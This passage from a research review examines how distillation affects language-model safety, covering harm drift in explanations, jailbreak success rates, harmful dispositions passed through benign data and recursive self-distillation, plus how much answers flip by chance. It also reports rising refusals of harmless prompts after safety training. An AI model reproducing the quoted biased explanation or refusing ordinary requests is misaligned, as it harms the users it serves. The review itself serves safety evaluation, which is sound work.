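Pan and colleagues studied a harm that can appear even in a correct answer. Safety training often teaches models to treat all demographic groups alike, but that is sometimes wrong. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates for a director of religious education, whereas a company hiring a software engineer should ignore ethnicity. In the main experiment, the student model, Llama-3-8B, had to judge, yes or no, whether a question called for recognizing real differences between groups, and explain its answer in a few sentences.

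The base student answered yes far too often and was right on only 11.3% of the questions where groups should be treated alike. More than a quarter of its outputs contained no clear yes or no.

The researchers' method, DART, has three stages: distill, audit and repair. In the first, the teacher, DeepSeek-Chat, received 4,800 training questions with their correct answers and wrote a short explanation for each. The student learned to reproduce the explanations and answers. Its accuracy rose from 38.98% to about 68.2%, and reached 68.84% after the repair stage. (The paper's separate results for the eight kinds of question average about 81% for the final student, which is hard to reconcile with that total. The gain is large either way.)

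But some explanations became more harmful, a change that Pan and colleagues call harm drift. In their example, the base student wrongly says that the diocese should ignore religion, but it gives a harmless reason, that hiring should depend on qualifications. The distilled student gives the correct answer but adds that Catholics have "superior moral understanding". A test that scores only the yes-or-no answer would count this as an improvement.

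### Auditing each explanation

In the audit stage, the researchers gave 1,624 test questions to both the base student and the distilled student and compared their explanations. A toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to be offensive or threatening, flagged pairs in which the distilled student's explanation scored more than 0.01 higher than the base student's. DeepSeek-Chat then judged each flagged pair, given the correct answer. It confirmed a case if the distilled student's explanation repeated or expanded on harmful content, treated a harmful assumption as normal, or missed a harm that the base student had pointed out.

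The audit found 435 cases of harm drift, or 26.8% of the questions, and the judge rated 283 of them severe. In 160 cases the base student's explanation had been safe, so these are closest to harmful flips. In the other 275, the explanation was already unsafe and distillation made it worse. A table with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would miss those 275 cases because their label would stay the same.

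The median toxicity score rose 7.1%, from 0.0000381 to 0.0000408, but it was still tiny. Anyone judging the harm by the median could easily have dismissed it.

Tang and Yen needed a different test to find the harm in their experiment. None of the HarmBench requests involved a choice between a delivery target and a pedestrian's safety, so rereading every answer would not have shown how their student models weigh the two. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, already had the right questions and answers, but accuracy measured only part of each answer. They found the harm by comparing the explanations one by one.

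The count of 435 is uncertain, however. On a sample of 200 pairs, human reviewers agreed with 84.5% of the cases the judge flagged, and the judge flagged 80.4% of the cases the humans found. The main audit also checked only whether the distilled student's explanation was worse, so the count doesn't show how many explanations improved. The base student often refused or gave a vague reply, which rarely contained an explanation that could be harmful, so some of the drift may have come from distillation getting the student to explain itself at all.

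The classifier's role is unclear too. After repair, 119 cases of drift remained, or 7.3% of the questions. If the classifier had flagged all of them by the same rule, at least 7.3% of the explanations would have scored above 0.01. But the paper reports that 95% of the repaired student's scores were no higher than about 0.0001. Either the rule changed or the counts depended more on the judge than the description suggests.

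### Repairing the explanations

For each of the 435 cases, the teacher wrote a safer explanation of the correct answer. The researchers added these to the original training data, repeating the ones for severe cases three times, and continued training. Harm drift fell by 72.6%, from 435 cases to 119, with almost no change in accuracy.

Pan and colleagues made this repair using the same test questions they then used to measure its success, which they acknowledge and call a deliberate choice. Accuracy had risen before the repair, so that gain doesn't depend on the repair, but the fall in drift may be smaller on new questions. A fairer test would repair the cases found in one set of questions and count drift in another.

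The final student's text was significantly less toxic on two of four other safety tests and no more toxic on the rest, but a hate-speech detector gave it worse scores on two. The researchers attribute most of this to detector errors. Human reviewers judged 83% of the HateCheck outputs with the largest score increases to be harmless, often because the student had quoted a hateful claim to reject it.

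Two methods of reducing the drift during distillation also lowered accuracy on questions calling for equal treatment. Stronger safety instructions for the teacher reduced the initial cases from 435 to 182, but accuracy fell from 71.6% to 59.6%. Limiting explanations to one or two sentences left 95 cases, fewer than the full repair did, but accuracy fell to 52.3%.

### Altered and ordinary teachers

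The subliminal-learning experiments, Konig and colleagues' transfer ratios and the gaps between Tang and Yen's students all depend on teachers that researchers deliberately altered. They show that an unwanted disposition can pass through harmless-looking data, but not how often this happens in ordinary distillation.

DART used an ordinary teacher whose explanations had the same kinds of harm on only 2.0% of questions, so the student can't simply have copied most of its harmful explanations from the teacher. Harm drift is therefore relevant to developers who have no reason to distrust their teacher, although the evidence comes from one kind of task.

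Tang and Yen's results also show that distillation can make a student less safe even when the teacher hasn't been sabotaged. Distilling from the original Mistral teacher reduced Qwen2.5's harm avoidance from 35.26% to 26.62%, even though the teacher scored 36.83%. The student's results on the refusal tests got worse too. Distilling from the original Qwen3 teacher raised the same student's harm avoidance by 10.3 points but also made it more willing to answer harmful requests, raising its unsafe-answer rate by 8.5 points on HarmBench and 14.8 on SORRY-Bench.

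## On-policy distillation that lowers the average

Distillation can also make a model much safer. In 2026, three research teams lowered unsafe-answer rates with on-policy distillation. Two used a modified copy of the student as the teacher, and the third used a small model that had learned safety during its original training.

### Distilling a hidden instruction

Safety training often makes a model worse at reasoning. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, put part of the blame on training with fixed answers. A student trained that way has to imitate every word of a text, although the choice between refusing and complying mostly happens in the first few tokens. Their method, OPSA, works like this:

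1. The researchers make two copies of a model. They freeze one, the teacher, and train the other, the student.
2. The student answers a prompt in the usual way.
3. The teacher reads the same prompt with a hidden instruction added. For a harmful prompt, the instruction allows nothing but a refusal. For a harmless one, it demands a helpful answer and forbids refusing.
4. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

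If the student opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", the teacher gives that token a low probability, and the student learns to avoid it. Where the two copies already agree, the student has almost nothing to correct. The student never sees the instruction, so it has to learn to refuse without it.

This works only if the instruction changes what the teacher does. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. In this report's terms, it is the rate of repairing flips, with the instruction as the treatment. They had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate instructions and chose one with a high flip rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction to "refuse silently" flipped 11% of the prompts. The chosen instruction, which also rules out partial answers and academic discussion,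 flipped 77.5%.

In small training runs, students trained with the mild instruction still answered 73% of HarmBench requests unsafely, compared with 5.1% for students trained with the chosen one. The paper's appendix shows that refusals of harmless prompts rose along with the flip rate, although the paper states that they did not. On WildBenign, a set of harmless prompts, the average refusal rate was 0.3% with the mild instruction and 23.5% with the chosen one.

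### Gains by model size

The main experiment used 40,000 training prompts and five reasoning models. The table gives percentages before and after OPSA, except in the last column.

| | HarmBench, unsafe | WildBenign, refused | Gain over ThinkSafe (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.20 → 4.42 | 0.20 → 7.62 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.00 → 0.25 | 0.00 → 20.79 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.70 → 1.83 | 0.50 → 11.27 | 0.30 |
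| R1-Distill-1.5B | 88.20 → 25.00 | 0.50 → 8.73 | 8.85 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 70.80 → 4.75 | 0.50 → 8.10 | 2.32 |

The last column shows the gains that the paper emphasizes, which are measured against ThinkSafe, not the original model. ThinkSafe is an earlier method that trains a model on safe answers the model wrote beforehand. The gains are in a score that combines three rates of unsafe answers with two rates of refusing harmless prompts. They are largest for the smallest models, partly because ThinkSafe had left Qwen3-8B little room to improve.

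The combined score can also rise while a model refuses more benign prompts. Qwen3-1.7B gained 3.05 points over ThinkSafe, but it refused 20.79% of WildBenign prompts, compared with 7.62% for ThinkSafe. The original model refused none of them.

A low average can also hide how many requests remain open to attack. Fu and colleagues tried 113 human-written jailbreak templates on each of 159 harmful requests, three times per template. Qwen3-8B with OPSA complied in only 0.70% of attempts, but for 61.6% of the requests, at least one of the 339 attempts succeeded. This was still an improvement over the original model, which complied with every request at least once.

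### Safety learned in pretraining

SafeLM-1.7B loses less safety than ordinary models when fine-tuned on harmless data, because its developers built safety into its pretraining. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The developers rewrote risky web pages as safer ones and turned the worst into refusals. But pretraining is expensive, and SafeLM is not very capable.

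*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang et al., 2026) used SafeLM as the teacher for three ordinary models, two of them larger than SafeLM. The students continued SafeLM's pretraining prompts, and SafeLM scored the continuations. The Llama students split words into tokens differently from SafeLM ("ammonium" is one token for SafeLM and two for Llama), so the researchers first grouped the tokens that covered the same text. They also mixed in ordinary instruction and safety training to keep the students useful.

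They then fine-tuned every model on grade-school math and measured unsafe answers on four tests. The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers before and after this training.

| Student | Ordinary safety training | Distilled from SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.58 → 14.16 | 0.16 → 5.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.55 → 18.74 | 1.70 → 11.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.47 → 16.66 | 0.44 → 11.86 |

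After the same safety training, SafeLM went from 0.16% to 0.80%, so the students gained only part of its resistance. Both the choice of teacher and the on-policy method mattered. SmolLM2 ended at 15.82% with an ordinary safety-trained teacher and at 15.47% when trained on text generated by SafeLM. Both results were slightly worse than without distillation.

The 8B student's 4.80-point advantage is less reliable than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from one test, TDC. The distilled student's unsafe rate there was 10%, compared with 28% for the student with ordinary training. TDC scores move in steps of two points, which suggests that the test has only 50 prompts and that the difference is nine answers. On JailbreakBench, the distilled student did worse, giving unsafe answers to 18% of requests compared with 15%. At least three of those 100 requests therefore got an unsafe answer from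 the distilled student and a safe one from the student with ordinary training.

The advantage also disappears if the later training is harmful enough. When Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the math examples with unsafe answers, the distilled SmolLM2 was no safer than the one with ordinary safety training.

### Training on fifty tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) creates a teacher by adding the refusal direction to a model's activations. This teacher refuses almost everything, including the question "Who is Larry Page?" To avoid passing this behavior on to the student, the method applies the training penalty to only 50 tokens, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", and uses just 100 harmful prompts.

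The average unsafe-answer rate over seven tests fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. On 805 harmless instructions, refusals rose from 1.37% to 2.73% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell slightly for Llama-3-8B. These were everyday instructions, so they would not show whether a student had started to refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### What a low final rate rules out

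As noted earlier, the share of tested prompts whose answers went from safe to unsafe can't exceed the final unsafe-answer rate or the share whose answers were safe at the start. All figures in this table are percentages.

| | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Most newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSA, Qwen3-1.7B, HarmBench | 63.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| OPSA, R1-Distill-1.5B, HarmBench | 88.20 | 25.00 | 11.80 |
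| SafeSteer, Qwen2.5-7B, SORRY-Bench | 19.32 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| SafeSteer, Llama-3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 17.27 | 17.09 | 17.09 |

For Qwen3-1.7B, the average is low enough that at most one HarmBench prompt in 400 can have gone from a safe answer to an unsafe one. This limit holds even when answers are random, because a prompt's probability of an unsafe answer can't rise by more than its final value. The average for Llama-3-8B reveals very little about individual prompts. It would look the same if SafeSteer had changed almost nothing or if it had made about 75 prompts' answers safe and about as many others unsafe.

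These caps depend on the judge. Fu and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that labels answers safe or unsafe, both to choose the hidden instruction and to score the students. Any kind of unsafe answer that Llama Guard tends to miss could have gone undetected at both stages.

All three papers give a separate rate for each test, but none compares the student's answers prompt by prompt before and after distillation, or breaks the rates down by kind of harm. The teacher flip rate is paired by prompt, but it describes the teacher before any training. SORRY-Bench's requests are already sorted by topic, so a breakdown would have taken Li and colleagues almost no extra work. Without these comparisons, the 32 unsafe answers behind Qwen2.5-7B's 7.27% could be legal advice that the model already gave before distillation or new help with serious crimes.

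The papers also differ in how well they check for over-refusal. OPSA measures it and reports a real increase. Shang and colleagues tested knowledge, common sense and math, but not whether their student models refuse harmless requests.

### When the gain depends on the teacher

Deliberative alignment is a form of response-based distillation. A reasoning model, the teacher, reads a safety policy and a prompt, then writes its reasoning and an answer. The student learns to reproduce both without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. The larger teachers wrote safer training answers, but their students were not reliably safer. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B as the student of four teachers from one family. The middle columns give unsafe-answer rates in percent on three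 sets of jailbreaks and harmful requests, and the last gives math accuracy after distillation.

| Teacher | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base student) | 40.5 | 24.8 | 29.7 | – |
| 1.5B | 18.8 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| 7B | 24.6 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 65.6 |
| 14B | 26.6 | 25.1 | 13.4 | 73.0 |
| 32B | 33.0 | 35.5 | 23.3 | 76.7 |

The smallest teacher produced the student that was safest and by far the worst at math. The larger Qwen2.5-14B, trained with the same teacher, lost 48% to 57% of its usefulness. It scored 27.4% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, barely better than guessing among four options.

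With the 32B teacher, the student improved on two tests and got worse on the third, WildJailbreak. The plain average of the three rates of unsafe answers fell from 31.7% to 30.6%, but the rate across all prompts rose from 31.1% to 33.5%, because WildJailbreak has 2,000 prompts and the other two tests have 1,718 between them. At least 214 WildJailbreak prompts went from a safe answer to an unsafe one. Some answers change by chance because the researchers sampled each one at random, but the net rise is far too large to be chance.

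For another student, Llama-3.2-1B, the effect of distillation depended on the teacher. The student became safer on all three tests with an 8B Llama teacher but less safe on all three with the 14B Qwen teacher, which raised its WildJailbreak rate from 18.7% to 44.1%.

Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe answers tended to occur when the distilled student's internal activations stayed closest to the base student's. This suggests that many of the remaining failures are old behavior that distillation didn't remove, though that can't fully explain cases where the rate of unsafe answers went up.

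Training on fixed text may be part of the problem. Similarly, when Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on safe answers from a 70B teacher, its unsafe-answer rate fell from 41.00% to 33.33% on WildJailbreak but rose from 35.70% to 49.08% on HarmBench. On-policy training doesn't guarantee safety either, since it also transferred the harm-accepting disposition of Tang and Yen's teacher.

### When the student becomes the next teacher

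OPSA's teacher stays frozen, whereas *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a teacher that changes during training. The experiments used 20 harmful prompts that two 14B models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, answered safely. The teacher was the same model as the student with a harmless cue added, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the student learned to match the teacher's predictions without the cue. After each update, the new student became the next teacher.

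The cues did not make the original models more compliant, but after repeated rounds with "Excellent", Qwen3's unsafe-answer rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 31% to 97% when the teacher wrote the answers. By the same limits as before, between 66% and 69% of the prompts became newly unsafe, which is nearly every prompt that had been safe. On-policy training raised the rate less, but it still reached 73% with the owl cue. In another on-policy experiment, simulated users praised every answer the model gave. The answers were refusals at first, but the unsafe-answer rate still rose to as much as 55%.

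Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, that the student learns this shift, and that the next teacher adds the cue again on top of it. The frozen-teacher test supports this account, since compliance did not rise when the cue was "Excellent" and the original model remained the teacher throughout. They ran that test only with teacher-written answers, so it doesn't directly show that freezing the teacher also protects on-policy students.

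The headline figures are close to a worst case because the researchers picked the stage of training when the models were most compliant. The effect also depended on the content of the cue, since "Do not help with my request" lowered compliance or left it about the same. Harmless training prompts did damage when they were selected for their predicted effect, but not when they were chosen at random.

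A safety test would reveal a rise this large, but a usefulness test would not, since scores for math and for following instructions did not fall. The result also matters for OPSA because Fu and colleagues propose updating the teacher during training as a natural next step. OPSA's instruction for harmful prompts resembles the cue that did no damage, but its instruction for harmless prompts forbids refusing, and nobody has tested what happens when the effect of that instruction compounds over repeated teacher updates.

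## Answers that change when the score does not, and answers that change by chance

Distillation papers mostly report averages, but researchers who update or compress models have been counting individual changed answers since at least 2016. Their results show how many answers can change while the average score stays steady. They also show that some answers change even when nobody has altered the model, so auditors have to measure how many do before attributing the rest to distillation.

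### Negative flips

An updated photo app can make fewer mistakes overall and still annoy its users by mislabeling old photos that the previous version got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these cases negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*. A negative flip is like a harmful flip, except that the new model gives a wrong label instead of an unsafe answer.

Two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights both scored 78.3% on a standard test, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If those disagreements split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new mistakes, called negative flips, on 5.2% of the images without changing the accuracy. Even moving from AlexNet, an early design, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on 3% of the images.

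Yan and colleagues' remedy was a form of distillation with the old model as the teacher. Their loss moves the new model's outputs toward the old model's and gives more weight to examples the old model got right. When they trained the same small classifier twice, the method cut negative flips from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Distillation can therefore preserve old answers as well as disturb them. A safety student's teacher is usually a model other than the student's own base version, so the training doesn't protect what the base version got right.

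Other researchers asked whether the damage follows a pattern. Hooker and colleagues compared compressed networks with the originals. According to Khan and Tiwari's summary in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the networks diverged on a narrow subset of examples even when overall accuracy matched. *Teacher's Pet* (2021) reported a similar problem with distillation, which improved image classifiers on average but made them worse on some classes.

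In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted how many of a language model's answers flipped between right and wrong after quantization, which rounds the model's weights to save memory. Across six quantization methods and seven tests, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but as many as 13.6% of the answers flipped.

These flips cancel out because models are less confident in their wrong answers, so those answers change more often. This offsets the fact that, on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only about one chance in three of becoming right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a 4-bit version of Llama2-70B changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers but only 5.0% of its right ones.

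### Decisions close to a tie

The best data on which answers flip come from reward models, which score answers so that a developer can pick the better of two. Reward models have so many answers to score that developers often quantize them to 4 bits. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested eight of these models. In the clearest case, a model with about a billion parameters chose the better answer in 88.41% of 2,985 pairs before quantization and 88.38% after. The net loss was one pair, but 60 decisions went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right. By the limits given earlier, the two averages alone would have allowed anywhere from 1 to 347 harmful flips.

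Call the gap between the two answers' scores the margin, m. Quantization adds some error to it, which Shewale and colleagues treat as a random draw from a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation σ. A decision flips if the error is larger than the margin and points the other way. The probability of that is

Φ(−|m| / σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

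For the billion-parameter model, σ was about 0.75. If a pair's original scores differed by that much, the decision should flip about one time in six, since Φ(−1) is 0.16. The chance falls to 2.3% with a margin of 1.5 and to about 0.003% with a margin of 3. If the original scores were exactly tied, either answer would be equally likely.

In all 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, at least 89% of the flips had margins smaller than 2σ. Small models flipped most because more of their decisions had margins this small. With one quantization method, the share was 24.9% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0% for a model with 8 billion.

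The formula is only a rough guide to the number of flips. It predicted too many in all 30 combinations. On a larger set of comparisons with the billion-parameter model, it predicted 3.65% when 2.45% flipped. It predicted too few for some language models that act as judges, in one case 23.6% when 37.6% flipped. On the main test, counting the flips in 200 examples gave a better forecast for the remaining ones. The margin is more useful for finding which decisions are at risk of flipping. In a random pair of one flipped and one unflipped decision, the flipped one had the smaller margin about 93% of the time. A safety tester could therefore group prompts in advance by how close the base student was to an unsafe answer.

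Random errors don't have to cancel out. Shewale and colleagues also gave the reward models 1,260 math problems with wrong but persuasive solutions. For four of the smaller models, one quantization method caused 146 harmful flips and only 54 helpful ones. This was partly because most of the close decisions had started out right, so more right decisions were at risk of flipping, even though each wrong one was more likely to flip. In another family of models, a different method had the opposite effect, with 13 harmful flips and 41 helpful ones. In a safety test where nearly all the answers start out safe, noise that isn't biased toward harm could likewise produce more harmful flips than helpful ones.

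### How far a student can be from its teacher

Logit-based and on-policy distillation both train a student by reducing its KL divergence from the teacher, so it would help to know how many decisions still differ when the divergence is small. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured this in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models by counting how often the most probable next token changed.

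For a given model and kind of text, the number of flips grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A small shift in a model's scores changes the margin between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift, but changes the KL divergence in proportion to the shift squared. Cutting the divergence by three quarters therefore only halves the number of flips. If distilled students behave the same way, they could still disagree with the teacher fairly often when the training loss is close to its minimum.

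A model's probabilities and its decisions may not change together, because the relationship depends on what was done to the model. Khan and Tiwari worked with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and picks one of several named options, for example to route a support ticket. Deleting the top six of its 28 layers changed the probabilities a lot but changed only 11 of 1,494 decisions.

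They also tested distillation directly. After deleting 8 or 12 layers, they trained the shortened model to match the full model's probabilities, using two passes through Laya's training questions. For comparison, they trained another copy on the correct answers. Flips in the table are decisions that differ from the full model's, and all figures are percentages.

| | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Flips, familiar tasks | Flips, new set of options | Flips, public test questions |
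|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers deleted | 54.6 | 44.0 | 25.3 | 62.5 |
| Then distilled | 87.4 | 8.6 | 11.4 | 45.0 |
| Or trained on correct answers | 88.1 | 9.7 | 15.4 | 44.4 |
| 8 layers deleted | 87.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 24.2 |
| Then distilled | 88.5 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 23.9 |

After 12 layers were removed, distillation brought accuracy on familiar tasks almost back to the full model's 88.0% and eliminated most of the flips on those tasks. On unfamiliar public test questions, 45% of decisions still differed from the full model's. The full model was close to guessing on those questions, getting 36.8% right with four options each, so many of its decisions were near ties and a changed answer was not necessarily worse.

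More surprisingly, when eight layers were deleted, distillation raised accuracy slightly but more than doubled the flips on familiar tasks. Someone looking only at accuracy would have thought the student had moved closer to its teacher. Khan and Tiwari suggest that the shortened model was already a close copy, and that the extra training changed weights that didn't need changing.

These flips are differences from the teacher, not from the student before distillation, so they are not harmful flips. None of these experiments tested refusals. Laya and the reward models decide in one step, whereas a refusal takes many tokens and then needs a judge to label it. Distillation also pushes a student in a particular direction, unlike random error.

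### The same prompt, twenty times

Larsen (2026) found in *The Instability of Safety* that refusals vary by chance. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

For Llama-3.1-8B, 32% of the prompts got more than one label across the 20 answers. When a different judge labeled the same answers, the figure was 27.3%. With the second judge, the figures for the other three models ranged from 18.4% to 27.7%.

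Some of these changes were only between a refusal and partial help. With three labels, an average of 24.9% of prompts across the four models changed label at least once. With two labels, the share was 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe and 11.4% if it counted as safe. A prompt with one different label in 20 answers is also much more stable than one whose answers are evenly split. For Llama, a single answer's label matched the most common label for its prompt 92.5% of the time.

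Answers to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89.3% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm varied that much. A large number of unstable prompts may therefore be weak evidence that answers to the most serious requests are unstable.

Instability matters for safety as well as for measurement, because an attacker can ask again. Among prompt-model pairs with at least one answer that fully complied, the median number of attempts needed to get one was about two.

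Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation, but over five runs the label still changed for 5.1% of prompts with Llama and 12.0% with Qwen3-8B. Llama wrote the same text all five times for 73.4% of the prompts, but Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suggests rounding as the likely cause. A computer rounds after each step of a calculation, and the order of the steps can depend on which other requests it is handling, so the results can differ slightly between runs. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model writes, and that token then affects the rest of the answer.

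One run at temperature zero is still a good basis for counting flips. For Llama, the label from a single run matched the most common label across the five runs 98.7% of the time. But the remaining 1.3% matters when the fraction harmed may be only a few percent.

### Different labels for the same answer

The drop from 32% to 27.3% came entirely from the judges, since Llama's answers were the same. The judges were Llama-3.1-70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers from two of the models, partly because most of the answers were plain refusals, which are easy to label. The Llama judge found full compliance in 5.6% of the answers and the Claude judge in 8.3%. On 940 answers, one judge labeled the answer a refusal and the other labeled it full compliance.

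If a tester uses the same judge throughout, a consistent difference of this kind affects both the base student and the distilled one. It can still distort the comparison if distillation changes answer style, as explained earlier. Larsen also looked at only the answers the judges agreed on. The share of prompts with more than one label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so most of the unstable prompts remained unstable. Judge error doesn't explain the whole drop, because the answers judges disagree on are often borderline ones that a model gives when its behavior really does vary.

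Identical answers give a cleaner measure of how often the judge's labels change by chance. For 154 prompts, Qwen2.5 wrote exactly the same text five times at temperature zero, yet the Claude judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. Across all temperatures, the judge gave different labels to 3.61% of the pairs of identical Qwen2.5 answers, compared with 0.44% for Llama. At the Qwen2.5 rate, about 36 of 1,000 labels would change even if none of the answers did.

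Larsen had left the Claude judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed. A lower temperature should help, and a tester can label each distinct text once and reuse the label. Reusing labels won't help when two answers differ by a word or two, as they often do.

The judge's numerical precision also has to stay the same. Shewale and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-7B, which they used as a judge to choose the better of two answers. One 4-bit version changed 6.37% of the choices, but accuracy rose by only 0.07 points because 94 choices got worse and 96 got better. A tester who labeled the base student's answers with the unquantized judge and the distilled student's with a 4-bit copy could find many flips that had nothing to do with distillation.

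### Restarting the server

The program that runs a model and handles requests can also change the model's answers. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured this with two of the internet company Cloudflare's decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options. They gave both models the same 2,400 questions under a series of conditions and counted how many decisions changed. Only the last row of the table involves a deliberate change to the model.

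| What changed | 9-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart in llama.cpp, original model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart in vLLM, original model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart in vLLM, 4-bit version | 20 | 22 |
| A different serving program | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Batches of eight instead of one question at a time | 8 | 15 |
| A different low-level routine for some layers | 10 | 14 |
| 4-bit quantization, both versions in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

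Restarting the 4-bit version in vLLM, a widely used serving program, changed 20 of the smaller model's decisions even though every setting was the same. This is the noise floor for the comparison. Quantization to 4 bits changed 139 decisions, about seven times as many, so most of its effect was real. The mildest quantization in the study, an 8-bit format in llama.cpp, another such program, changed only 21 of the smaller model's decisions. With the same noise floor, that effect would be hard to distinguish from chance.

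The noise floor varied. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the larger model's 4-bit version three times. Two of the runs differed on only four decisions, but each differed from the third on 22. A tester who had restarted the server only once might have seen just the four differences and underestimated the noise by a factor of five. The cause is still unknown. On a single graphics processor, Khan and Tiwari changed the batch size and the order of the questions and found no flips in 2,294 decisions.

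The number of flips varied much less between runs than the list of flipped decisions did. Compared with the original model, the three runs changed 137, 139 and 137 decisions, but not all the same ones. An audit can estimate with some confidence how many prompts got worse and still be wrong about several of the individual prompts. It makes sense to rerun a prompt before trying to fix a harmful flip.

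In the same study, flips also nearly cancelled out in another 4-bit version of the larger model, which got six fewer of the full 31,275 questions right than the original did. It got 436 questions wrong that the original had got right, got 430 right that the original had got wrong, and swapped one wrong answer for another on 134. The server could not have caused most of these flips, because no comparison without quantization changed more than 156 decisions on the same questions.

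For safety tests the floor may well be higher than for these models, because a long answer has more places where a near tie can change what follows. Larsen's figures for identical text support this, as do those of Dutta and colleagues. They found that two kinds of quantization flipped 12% to 30% of answers on grade-school math, which takes several steps to solve, but only 2% to 4% on short trivia questions. However, the math was also harder, which by itself makes flips more common.

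### Training the student again

A developer who repeats the distillation with the same data and settings will get a different student, which may fail on different prompts. The two image classifiers that disagreed on 10.4% of images show how large this effect can be when training starts from scratch.

Fraser and colleagues distinguished two sources of random variation in their fine-tuning experiments. They ran the same safety test five times on a single model at temperature 0.7, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. They then compared five models trained with different random seeds. As described earlier, the SORRY-Bench scores differed by as much as 73% to 82%, so at least 40 of the 440 requests got an unsafe answer from one model and a safe one from another. Some of that difference came from sampling, because these tests also used a temperature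 of 0.7.

The main finding held despite this variation. Fine-tuning substantially raised the unsafe-answer rate with both models and both datasets. Smaller effects were less reliable. On average, the Llama models were less safe at temperature 0.7 than at zero, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model might have concluded the opposite.

Distilled students can differ from one another in the same way. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small students to answer biomedical questions, using GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as the teacher. When 20 students started from identical weights and learned from identical teacher answers, their answers were almost equally close in meaning to the teacher's. Small random changes to the starting weights made the students differ much more, and could also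 make their answers less similar to the teacher's. Cui and Pei measured similarity in meaning, so their result doesn't show how much refusals would vary.

Most developers start from the same published weights every time, but the resulting students can still differ. In Zhang and colleagues' multilingual experiment, one of the four Llama students gave far fewer invalid answers than the other three. One possible reason is that LoRA adds new weights to the student, some of which start at random values. The four students may have differed more on individual prompts than in their averages.

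### Telling the sources apart

An audit has to separate four sources of random variation: the judge, the sampling of answers, the serving software and the training run. A tester can measure each by repeating that step and keeping the rest the same.

| Source | Keep the same | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | The answers | The labeling |
| Sampling | The model and the server | The answers, with new random seeds |
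| Serving software | The model, at temperature zero | The answers, after a restart or on another server |
| Training run | The data and the settings | The distillation, with a new random seed |

New answers need new labels, so every row below the first also includes some judge error. Labeling the same sample of texts twice shows how much error to expect. The tester should take these measurements on both the base student and the distilled one, because their noise can differ. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuned models were generally noisier.

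Which of these repeats an audit needs depends on the question it is meant to answer. A company deciding whether to release a particular student can skip the last one, because its users will get answers only from that student. It does need to test on the server and at the temperature it will use. A researcher who wants to know whether a distillation method makes answers to certain prompts unsafe needs several students. If the answer to a prompt becomes unsafe in only one student out of five, the method may have had little to do with it, but chance in a single training run can't explain a change that appears in all five.

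## Aspirin, birth signs and subgroups that are not real

Splitting the results by language or by kind of harm can reveal damage that doesn't show in the average. It will also produce differences that are due only to chance, and more groups will produce more of them. The best-known warning about this comes from a heart-attack trial whose researchers sorted patients by birth sign.

### Twelve birth signs

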